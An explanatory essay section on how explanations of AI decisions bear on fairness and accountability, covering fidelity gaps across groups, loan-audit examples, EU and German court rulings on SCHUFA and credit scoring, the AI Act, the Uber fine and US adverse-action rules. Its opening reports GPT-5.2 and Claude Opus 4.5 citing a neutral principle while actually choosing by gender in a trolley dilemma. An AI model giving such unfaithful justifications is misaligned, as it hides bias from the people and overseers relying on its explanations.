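A language model can justify a choice with a neutral principle that it doesn't apply neutrally. Mayne and colleagues used moral dilemmas to test whether explanations help predict a model's answers. In one, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle meant continuing and killing the four women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

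GPT-5.2 chose the action that killed the men in both versions. Its first explanation doesn't mention gender, so a reader who saw only that version would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered. This is one striking pair of answers, and each model answered each version only once, so finding out how stable the preference is would require running both versions many times.

A swap works well here because the two versions differ only in gender. It is less informative about the loans, because the result depends on what else changes when an applicant's group is switched from two to one. If her postcode stays the same, so does the result, and the bank passes. If her postcode also changes to match where group one lives, her average chance of approval rises from 38% to 62%. Popoola and Sheppard describe counterfactual fairness as requiring that a prediction stay the same when the protected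 attribute changes in a causally consistent way. Applying it to the bank therefore requires a theory of how ethnicity affects where people live. Some critics cited by Deck and colleagues doubt that such swaps make sense at all, because many supposed effects of an attribute like sex are part of what it means socially.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that language models' misleading explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs the concepts most relevant to a task, and not an attempt to obscure social bias. It would therefore be wrong to generalize from the dilemma. They looked at the explanations that had misled all five of their predictors. For each feature of a case, they divided the share of such explanations among pairs of cases that differed in that feature by the share among pairs that didn't. This ratio, called the relative risk, is 1 if changing the feature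 makes no difference. When models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, it was about 1.0 for sex, race and age, about 1.25 to 1.3 for occupation, and 1.4 to 1.6 for education (the paper gives different figures in its text and its chart). For predictions of whether breast cancer would return, radiation therapy had the highest relative risk, at 1.83. In the moral dilemmas, a feature called social values had a slightly raised relative risk of about 1.1.

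These figures are reassuring only in that explanations were no more misleading when sex or race changed than when they stayed the same. The models may still have treated men and women unequally, and the figures can't reveal a bias that works through occupation or education. For example, an explanation could correctly attribute a prediction of low income to someone's occupation, and help predict the model's other answers, even if most people in that occupation were women.

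### Worse explanations for some groups

An explanation can be less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity (how often an explanation's simple model agrees with the original model) separately by sex or race. It used four data sets, on incomes, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants.

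All the explanations had an average fidelity above 85%, but fidelity sometimes differed widely between groups. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, its fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. In the income data, its fidelity for men and women differed by 21 points. The gaps were only 1 to 2 points in the other two data sets, and they were also much smaller for a simpler type of model. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority.

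SHAP had no gaps when it used all the inputs, but this is a weak argument in its favor. Its values agree with the model by construction because they always add up to the model's output, even when they tell the reader very little. When SHAP used fewer inputs to make the explanations shorter, gaps appeared.

Unequal fidelity can mislead an auditor who judges the bank by a simple model that imitates it. Let $B(x)$ be 1 if the bank's model approves applicant $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E(x)$ be the same for the imitation. The imitation's mean error in group $g$ is $r_g$, the average of $E(x) - B(x)$. Its approval rate in each group is therefore the bank's rate plus $r_g$, and subtracting one group from the other gives the theorem of Balagopalan and colleagues:

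$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = r_1 - r_2.$$

Suppose the bank's postcode model approves 62% of group one and 38% of group two, but an imitation of it approves 55% and 45%. The imitation shows a gap of 10 points instead of 24, which makes the bank look much fairer than it is. Comparing fidelity between the groups might not expose the problem. If the imitation wrongly refuses 7% of group one, wrongly approves 7% of group two and otherwise agrees with the bank, its fidelity is 93% in both groups. An auditor therefore has to check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

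Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by giving more weight to cases the explanation had got wrong. For neural networks, this helped LIME on three of the four data sets, although gaps of 1 to 2 points sometimes remained. Training the original model to be fairer also helped in some cases. For one method applied to the law students, the average difference in fidelity between racial groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap was no smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on the model's threshold.

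To estimate the consequences, they simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on explanations. Larger gaps in fidelity led to larger gaps in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. They estimated that, with 60,000 applicants a year, the gap in fidelity would lead to wrong decisions for more than 200. The simulation involved no real officers and took its assumptions about how people react to explanations from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and test questions. The result is a reason to run the experiment with people, but the figure of 200 is not a forecast.

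Popoola and Sheppard define fair explanations more strictly. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved. The model counts debt more heavily against one of them and gives the other more credit for income. Any comparison of approvals would miss this. They therefore require that people who are alike in all relevant respects receive the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

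$$P\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b\bigr).$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ is the group, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ stands for the relevant features. The difficulty is deciding which features are relevant. The bank passes perfectly if postcode counts, because neighbours with the same finances get the same letter, but fails if it doesn't, because people in group one are four times as likely to get the letter for A. We can use the formula to state this disagreement precisely, but we have to decide on other grounds whether postcode is relevant.

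The same explanation may be more useful to one group than another. A bank might tell every rejected applicant to save another $10,000. Someone who can save $5,000 a year needs two years, while someone who can save $2,000 needs five. If slower savers are more common in one group, the same advice gives that group less chance to change the decision. Deck and colleagues note that ordinary measures of fairness don't capture such differences in recourse.

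Popoola and Sheppard also propose "epistemic fairness", which means that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. According to their survey of more than 300 publications, no existing metric measures it. Researchers could start by giving people from each group the same letters, asking them to predict the model's decision in new cases, and comparing their scores. A letter in formal English might lead to good scores on average but poor ones among recent immigrants.

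### What explanations add to a statistical audit

Some scholars cited by Deck and colleagues argue that fairness audits don't need explanations. They are right about statistical parity. An auditor who knows that the bank approved 620 people in group one and 380 in group two has all the evidence she needs, and 2,000 truthful letters explaining the decisions would add nothing. The letters can't replace the count either. To count approvals by group, she needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, which the bank may not have recorded.

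But the count doesn't show why the approval rates differ. A model that ignored postcodes and favoured group one could also approve 62% and 38%. The auditor would want to treat the two models differently, and explanations can help her tell them apart. If they point to the postcode, she can confirm that the model uses it by changing the postcodes in a set of test applications and running the model again. She might then ask the bank to retrain the model without it. She would still have to repeat the count afterwards, because another input, such as the applicant's school, may carry much of the same information.

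Explanations can also suggest comparisons that an auditor hadn't thought of. In an invented example, a bank approves half the applicants in each of two groups, but it ignores debts in group one and refuses everyone with debts in group two. The approval rates are equal, so an audit that compares only those rates would miss the difference. If explanations for group two keep citing debt and those for group one never do, the auditor knows to compare applicants with debts, and she will find that the bank refuses all of those in group two. She has to collect the explanations herself or check how the bank chose them. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment showing that providers have an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. There are also methods for making a biased model look harmless.

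Once the auditor knows the size of the gap and its cause, someone still has to decide whether the bank may use postcodes. Suppose people in B default more often because a local factory closed. The bank can argue that the postcode predicts a real risk. An applicant from B who has a secure job elsewhere can answer that the bank is refusing her because of her neighbours' circumstances. More data might show that the postcode adds little to the prediction once the model includes where people work, which would weaken the bank's case. If it still adds a lot, the dispute is about which risks an individual should have to bear, and neither approval rates nor explanations can settle that.

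## Accountability: who must explain, to whom, and with what consequences

When a bank and an applicant disagree about whether the bank may use postcodes, somebody with power over the bank has to settle the matter, because a good explanation can show what the bank did but can't make it stop.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, can question and judge the actor, which may face consequences. A bank that described its whole model on a website would be open, but it wouldn't be accountable if nobody could question or punish it.

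An invented case shows how little an explanation achieves without the rest of the relationship.

| Part of the relationship | Example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The bank tells a regulator that its model marks down applicants from postcode B | The regulator has to guess where to look |
| Questions | The regulator asks for approval rates by ethnic group | The bank chooses what the regulator learns |
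| Judgement | The regulator decides that the bank may not use postcodes | The bank's opinion of its own conduct stands |
| Consequences | The regulator fines the bank and orders it to change the model | The bank can admit everything and carry on |

The applicant isn't a forum in the full sense, because she can't overrule the bank. But the letter she receives can help her decide whether to complain to someone who can. It also commits the bank to a claim that a regulator with access to the model can test.

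It can be hard to say who must explain a decision. A bank may buy its scores from a credit bureau, which may use another company's software. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes decades of "organised irresponsibility" in Germany, where banks referred rejected customers to the credit bureau SCHUFA, which replied that the decision was the bank's. Public bodies can also use software to avoid responsibility. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) recalls the Dutch childcare benefits cases, where officials relied on the results of opaque risk-assessment tools because the "computer said so", and the tools contributed to discrimination against families.

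### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, has applied since 2018. Article 22 generally forbids purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know whether an organisation makes such decisions about them, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for them. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Górski notes that the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble.

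On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The bureau, SCHUFA, had argued that it only supplies the score and leaves the decision to the lender. If that were right, the lender would have to explain a calculation it doesn't know, and the bureau that does know it would have no duty to explain it to the applicant.

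The court clarified what an explanation must contain in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. As Wery (2025) explains in *Décision automatisée*, the reason is that a person needs to understand the underlying logic to check the decision.

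The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. Because it must describe what was "actually applied", a bureau can't give a convenient but inaccurate account of the decision, or an accurate one that CK couldn't follow, such as a bare formula. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the advice about $14,000, and it can mislead in the same ways. The court didn't require a bureau to say how long the advice would remain valid or which other changes would undo it.

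### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. Four of these people sued because they couldn't understand their scores. SCHUFA had already sent the four tables of every score it had passed on in the previous 12 months, with a rating, a probability that the person would meet their obligations, and the risk associated with each type of data (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026).

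According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, one claimant's table showed that the probabilities SCHUFA had reported to the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain the difference. There may have been a good reason, since SCHUFA calculates different scores for different purposes. But the letter didn't give the claimant enough information to tell whether the bank had asked about different products, his finances had changed, or one of the figures was a mistake.

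The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled partly in the claimants' favour in October 2025. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set those rulings aside as far as they went against SCHUFA. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the cases go back to Dresden for a new hearing. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, found much in the written judgments that helps consumers. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. Dresden now has to examine each score separately, and the claimants have to reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

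The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A case before Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (gesetzefinden.at, 2026) shows why this is hard to prove. A mail-order company checked whether a customer could pay by invoice or in instalments. It could get a credit report from its own group's bureau or an outside one, and it also calculated its own score. A bad result from any of these could lead to an automatic refusal, and a customer can't see which one caused it.

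Under the German judgments, if SCHUFA sends a company a customer's score and the company rejects the customer soon afterwards, the court presumes that the score caused the rejection. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. According to Rijo, the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

But people who only want to know how SCHUFA rates them have no right to the deeper explanation. Hubrig objects that this turns a right meant to give people control over their data into a tool for limiting damage after they have lost a loan or a flat. The objection is strong in practice, because a rejected tenant gets the explanation only after somebody else has taken the flat, but it is weaker as a reading of the law. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" where there is an automated decision, so a court could extend the duty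 to other cases but doesn't have to. The judges even doubted whether the duty covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

The four letters date from 2023, and SCHUFA has since replaced its method. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026) dates the change to 17 March 2026. SCHUFA presents the new score, which has 12 criteria, as more transparent, but the vzbv report deals with complaints about its transparency. The judgments still matter because the duty they interpret also applies to the new score and to other companies that score people.

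### Trade secrets

SCHUFA argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal its protected algorithm. There is something to this. Suppose a score $s$ is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs:

$$s = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

The formula has $d+1$ unknown weights. A competitor who collected $d+1$ letters with exact inputs and exact scores could usually solve for all of them. With six inputs, seven letters would be enough. A similar method would work on a more complicated model, but it would take more letters.

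The argument doesn't justify refusing every explanation, though. A company can tell someone by letter that a missed payment counted heavily against them and a short credit history counted a little, without giving competitors any equations. The German judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim of secrecy, so the company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a business secret.

Earlier rulings differed on how much must be disclosed. Górski cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the method behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could stay secret as long as the decision had a separate rationale. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required disclosure only of the weights that apply across all cases, not those for the individual. European courts have generally balanced disclosure against secrecy by requiring companies to reveal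 the categories of data and main factors, but not source code or exact parameters.

*CK* also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't decide in advance that trade secrets always prevail. This procedure takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy, and allows someone with technical training to examine the full method. But it depends on the authority having such a person on its staff and the applicant being willing to wait.

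Górski argues that source code and weights would be of no practical use to most consumers. If so, a company can usually keep its code secret from the applicant without harming her. Regulators are in a different position, and the EU's AI Act allows market surveillance authorities to obtain the source code of high-risk systems under certain conditions.

### New duties for lenders and suppliers

Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, loan applicants can ask for human intervention if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to help assess them. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. Applicants can also express their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive works through national laws, and Germany also introduced a new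 rule on scoring in its data protection act on the same day.

Górski points out that the threshold is much lower than under the GDPR. The applicant only has to show that the assessment involved automated processing, not that the score was decisive. For loans, this solves much of the problem that the lightning-and-thunder rule was meant to address. It doesn't help a person looking for a flat, because a tenancy isn't a credit agreement.

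The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and postponed most of these duties.

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision, including a bureau whose score is decisive | The person concerned, on request | The logic, significance and likely consequences | 25 May 2018 |
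| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The applicant, on request | The credit assessment and the role of automated processing in it | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organisation that uses the system | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The affected person, on request | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Originally 2 August 2026 |

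Article 13 could make the other explanations better, since a bank can't explain a model it bought but doesn't understand. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, so it seems to have kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

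Loan applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 after a decision either. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces it for credit scoring. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk system but describes the duties under Article 86 without this limit. Górski's reading fits the wording better, but a court may still find differences between the two rights that leave Article 86 some role. Article 86 will matter more where no comparable law exists, for instance when an employer uses a high-risk system to reject a job applicant.

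### The fine against Uber

The largest recent penalty in this area was for how Uber blocked drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer reviews were too low, and permanently blocked those whose reviews stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, and had not told drivers enough about them, in breach of Article 13. Uber has ended the violations but has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision.

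The case contains all the parts of Bovens's accountability relationship. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, collected complaints from 171 drivers and took them to the French authority. The case then went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. A single driver would have struggled to prove that no person had looked at his case, but an authority could investigate Uber's procedures.

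The summary gives a single fine of €824,990,000 for both breaches, so it doesn't show how much was for the poor explanation. Better information alone would not have made the automatic blocking lawful. The fine also came late, since the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and it doesn't compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. If the fine survives the appeal, it may still give other companies a strong reason to involve people in such decisions and to tell those affected how the decisions are made.

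### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify a consumer of a refusal within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The same rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that a score caused the refusal.

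A bank can't just tell a rejected applicant that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, it must also disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to her. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that the complexity of a lender's algorithm doesn't excuse it from giving specific reasons. The Bureau can withdraw that guidance, but doing so wouldn't remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

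In other respects, the rules require less than EU law. The bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. If a credit bureau's report played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to tell her that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give her the reasons for it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in 2023, but the EU's court rejected it for cases where the score is decisive. But the American applicant also learns the bureau's name and has the right to a free copy of her report, which she can check for mistakes.

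The commentary describes two ways a bank can select reasons from a scoring system. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. In the earlier invented model, each year of age adds 0.01, each $1,000 in the account adds 0.02, and the bank approves scores of at least 0.60. Suppose applicants who only just pass are, on average, 36 years old and have $12,000 in the account.

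| Comparison | Shortfall for age | Shortfall for balance | Reason ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (average 45 years, $9,000) | 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.13 | 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 | Age |
| Applicants who only just pass (average 36 years, $12,000) | 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04 | 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 | Balance |

Both methods comply, so the official guidance allows the discretion that Bordt and colleagues worried about. The bank's model has only two factors, so the bank can list both. But if the model had 30 factors and the bank listed four, its choice of method could determine whether the applicant learned that her age had counted against her.

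### Two letters to the applicant

A refusal from an American bank that uses this two-factor model could read as follows, with the legal statement at the end shortened:

> We are unable to approve your loan application. The principal reasons are your insufficient account balance and your age. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants based on race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. The agency that oversees our compliance with this law is [name and address].

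The second reason may be lawful. Regulation B lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as they don't count old age against applicants who are 62 or over. The letter doesn't explain this, so the applicant may suspect discrimination. A lawyer or the agency could tell her that the bank might be within its rights.

She learns from the letter which facts counted against her, but not what the bank has recorded about them, so she wouldn't notice if its records showed $400 instead of $4,000. She also can't tell whether she needs to save another $500 or $50,000. The letter is more useful for accountability than for planning her savings, because she can complain or sue for damages if she thinks the bank broke the law, and the bank faces consequences if she wins.

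Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a European bank with the same model could answer a request for an explanation like this (the amounts are left in dollars for comparison):

> A computer model assessed your application using only your age (32) and your account balance ($4,000), not other facts such as your job. Older applicants and those with higher balances get higher scores, because older customers and customers with more savings have repaid our loans more often. Your score was 0.40, and we require 0.60. At your present age, a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. This figure applies to our current model, which we may change before you apply again. You can tell us about facts that we missed or recorded wrongly, and ask a member of staff to review the assessment and our decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

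No court has yet ruled on such a letter under the directive, but it seems to contain what the law requires. The applicant can compare the recorded balance with her bank statement. She can plan her savings, knowing from the warning (adapted from the explanation cards of Günther and colleagues) that the plan could fail. She can send the bank her new employment contract, although whether the bank should then reverse its decision depends on the evidence. If she thinks it unfair that the bank counted her age, 32, against her, she can show a court the letter's clear statement of that practice.

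She still can't check that the letter is true. The reviewer also works for the bank and doesn't have to change the result. A bank could get fewer requests for review by writing a friendlier letter, since explanations can make people less inclined to appeal. She needs someone outside the bank who can run the model, but neither letter gives her access to such a person.

### Explanation or justification

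The European letter gives a reason for using age and balance, which is that they predicted repayment in the past. LIME and SHAP don't give such reasons. Górski thinks this is the main fault of technical explanations and argues that the law should require a justification instead.

Górski takes the distinction from the philosophy of science, which separates how someone arrived at a conclusion from the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show that they support her judgment, but nobody expects her to describe the mental process that led her to it. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert has decided the matter. By the same reasoning, a bank that buys a score should have to explain why the score justifies a refusal. Górski calls a purely technical answer a "regulatory fiction" because it formally complies with the law but gives the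 consumer nothing to act on.

Górski cites research in which lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods didn't know how to interpret it. They were used to facts and arguments, but the software gave them passages of text with some words highlighted. As a model for better explanations, Górski points to guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board. Under these guidelines, an organisation should explain which categories of data it uses and why they are relevant, how it builds a profile and why the profile matters, and how it uses the profile to decide about the person.

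Demanding a justification is most valuable in cases like the postcode example. A SHAP value can show that living in B lowered the applicant's score. To justify this, the lender would also have to defend counting her neighbours' defaults against her, and she or a court could then dispute that defence.

But the comparison with a judge has a weakness, because a bank's stated reasons don't constrain its model the way a judge's constrain her. A higher court can overturn her judgment if her reasons don't support it, and lawyers will quote them in later cases. If a bank's model refuses everyone under 35 but the bank cites an applicant's low balance, her lawyer could defeat that argument without changing the model.

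The words "actually applied" in *CK* therefore count against replacing explanation with justification. A bank has to establish what its model did before it can defend the decision, and that takes technical methods. Górski partly accepts this by proposing that staff turn technical results into something the consumer can use. Górski also considers letting language models write the justifications, backed by a layer of logical rules. This makes the problem more urgent, because a language model can write a persuasive justification whether or not it matches the decision.

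Sovrano and colleagues are more hopeful about technical methods. They had a legal expert work out which properties the AI Act requires of an explanation, marked ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, and combined the marks into a score for each article. For Article 86, they require faithfulness, robustness (similar cases get similar explanations, and nobody can easily manipulate them) and brevity. Each mark becomes a fraction of 5, and a property that the law only partly requires counts half. Anchors, for example, got 1 for stability, which is fully required, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which is partly required. Their robustness is therefore

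$$\frac{1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.33.$$

The overall score is the average of the scores for the three properties. The table shows this score for four methods, including DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
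| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also comes first for the other articles Sovrano and colleagues studied. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance, and the marks are a matter of judgement. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. They checked that the ranking stays the same when the legal weights change slightly, but this doesn't test the marks. SHAP's lead depends on its perfect marks for faithfulness. If these fell from 5 to 3, SHAP would tie with DiCE, and anchors would come first. Someone who has read Günther and colleagues' theorems might well lower the faithfulness marks, because SHAP values can't rule out anything about a sufficiently complicated model.

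The ranking also doesn't measure what Górski cares about most, which is whether the applicant can understand the explanation or do anything with it. Sovrano and colleagues exclude presentation on purpose, arguing that the law mainly governs content and a reasonable level of clarity, and that an explanation may address an average customer instead of each individual. That is a fair reading of the law, but it means that the highest-scoring method produces figures that someone must still explain to the applicant. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP as the evidence and adding counterfactuals or simple rules for readers who need something shorter.

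Some legal scholars defended explanation rights without tying them to any particular method. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that the GDPR does contain such a right and that "meaningful" depends on what the information is for. At a minimum, the information should enable people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. *CK* took a similar approach in 2025.

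This test reduces the need to choose between explanation and justification, because different rights call for different information. To correct a mistake or plan her savings, the applicant needs to know what the model did with her data. To argue that the bank shouldn't consider her age at all, she also needs to know why the bank thinks it acceptable to do so.
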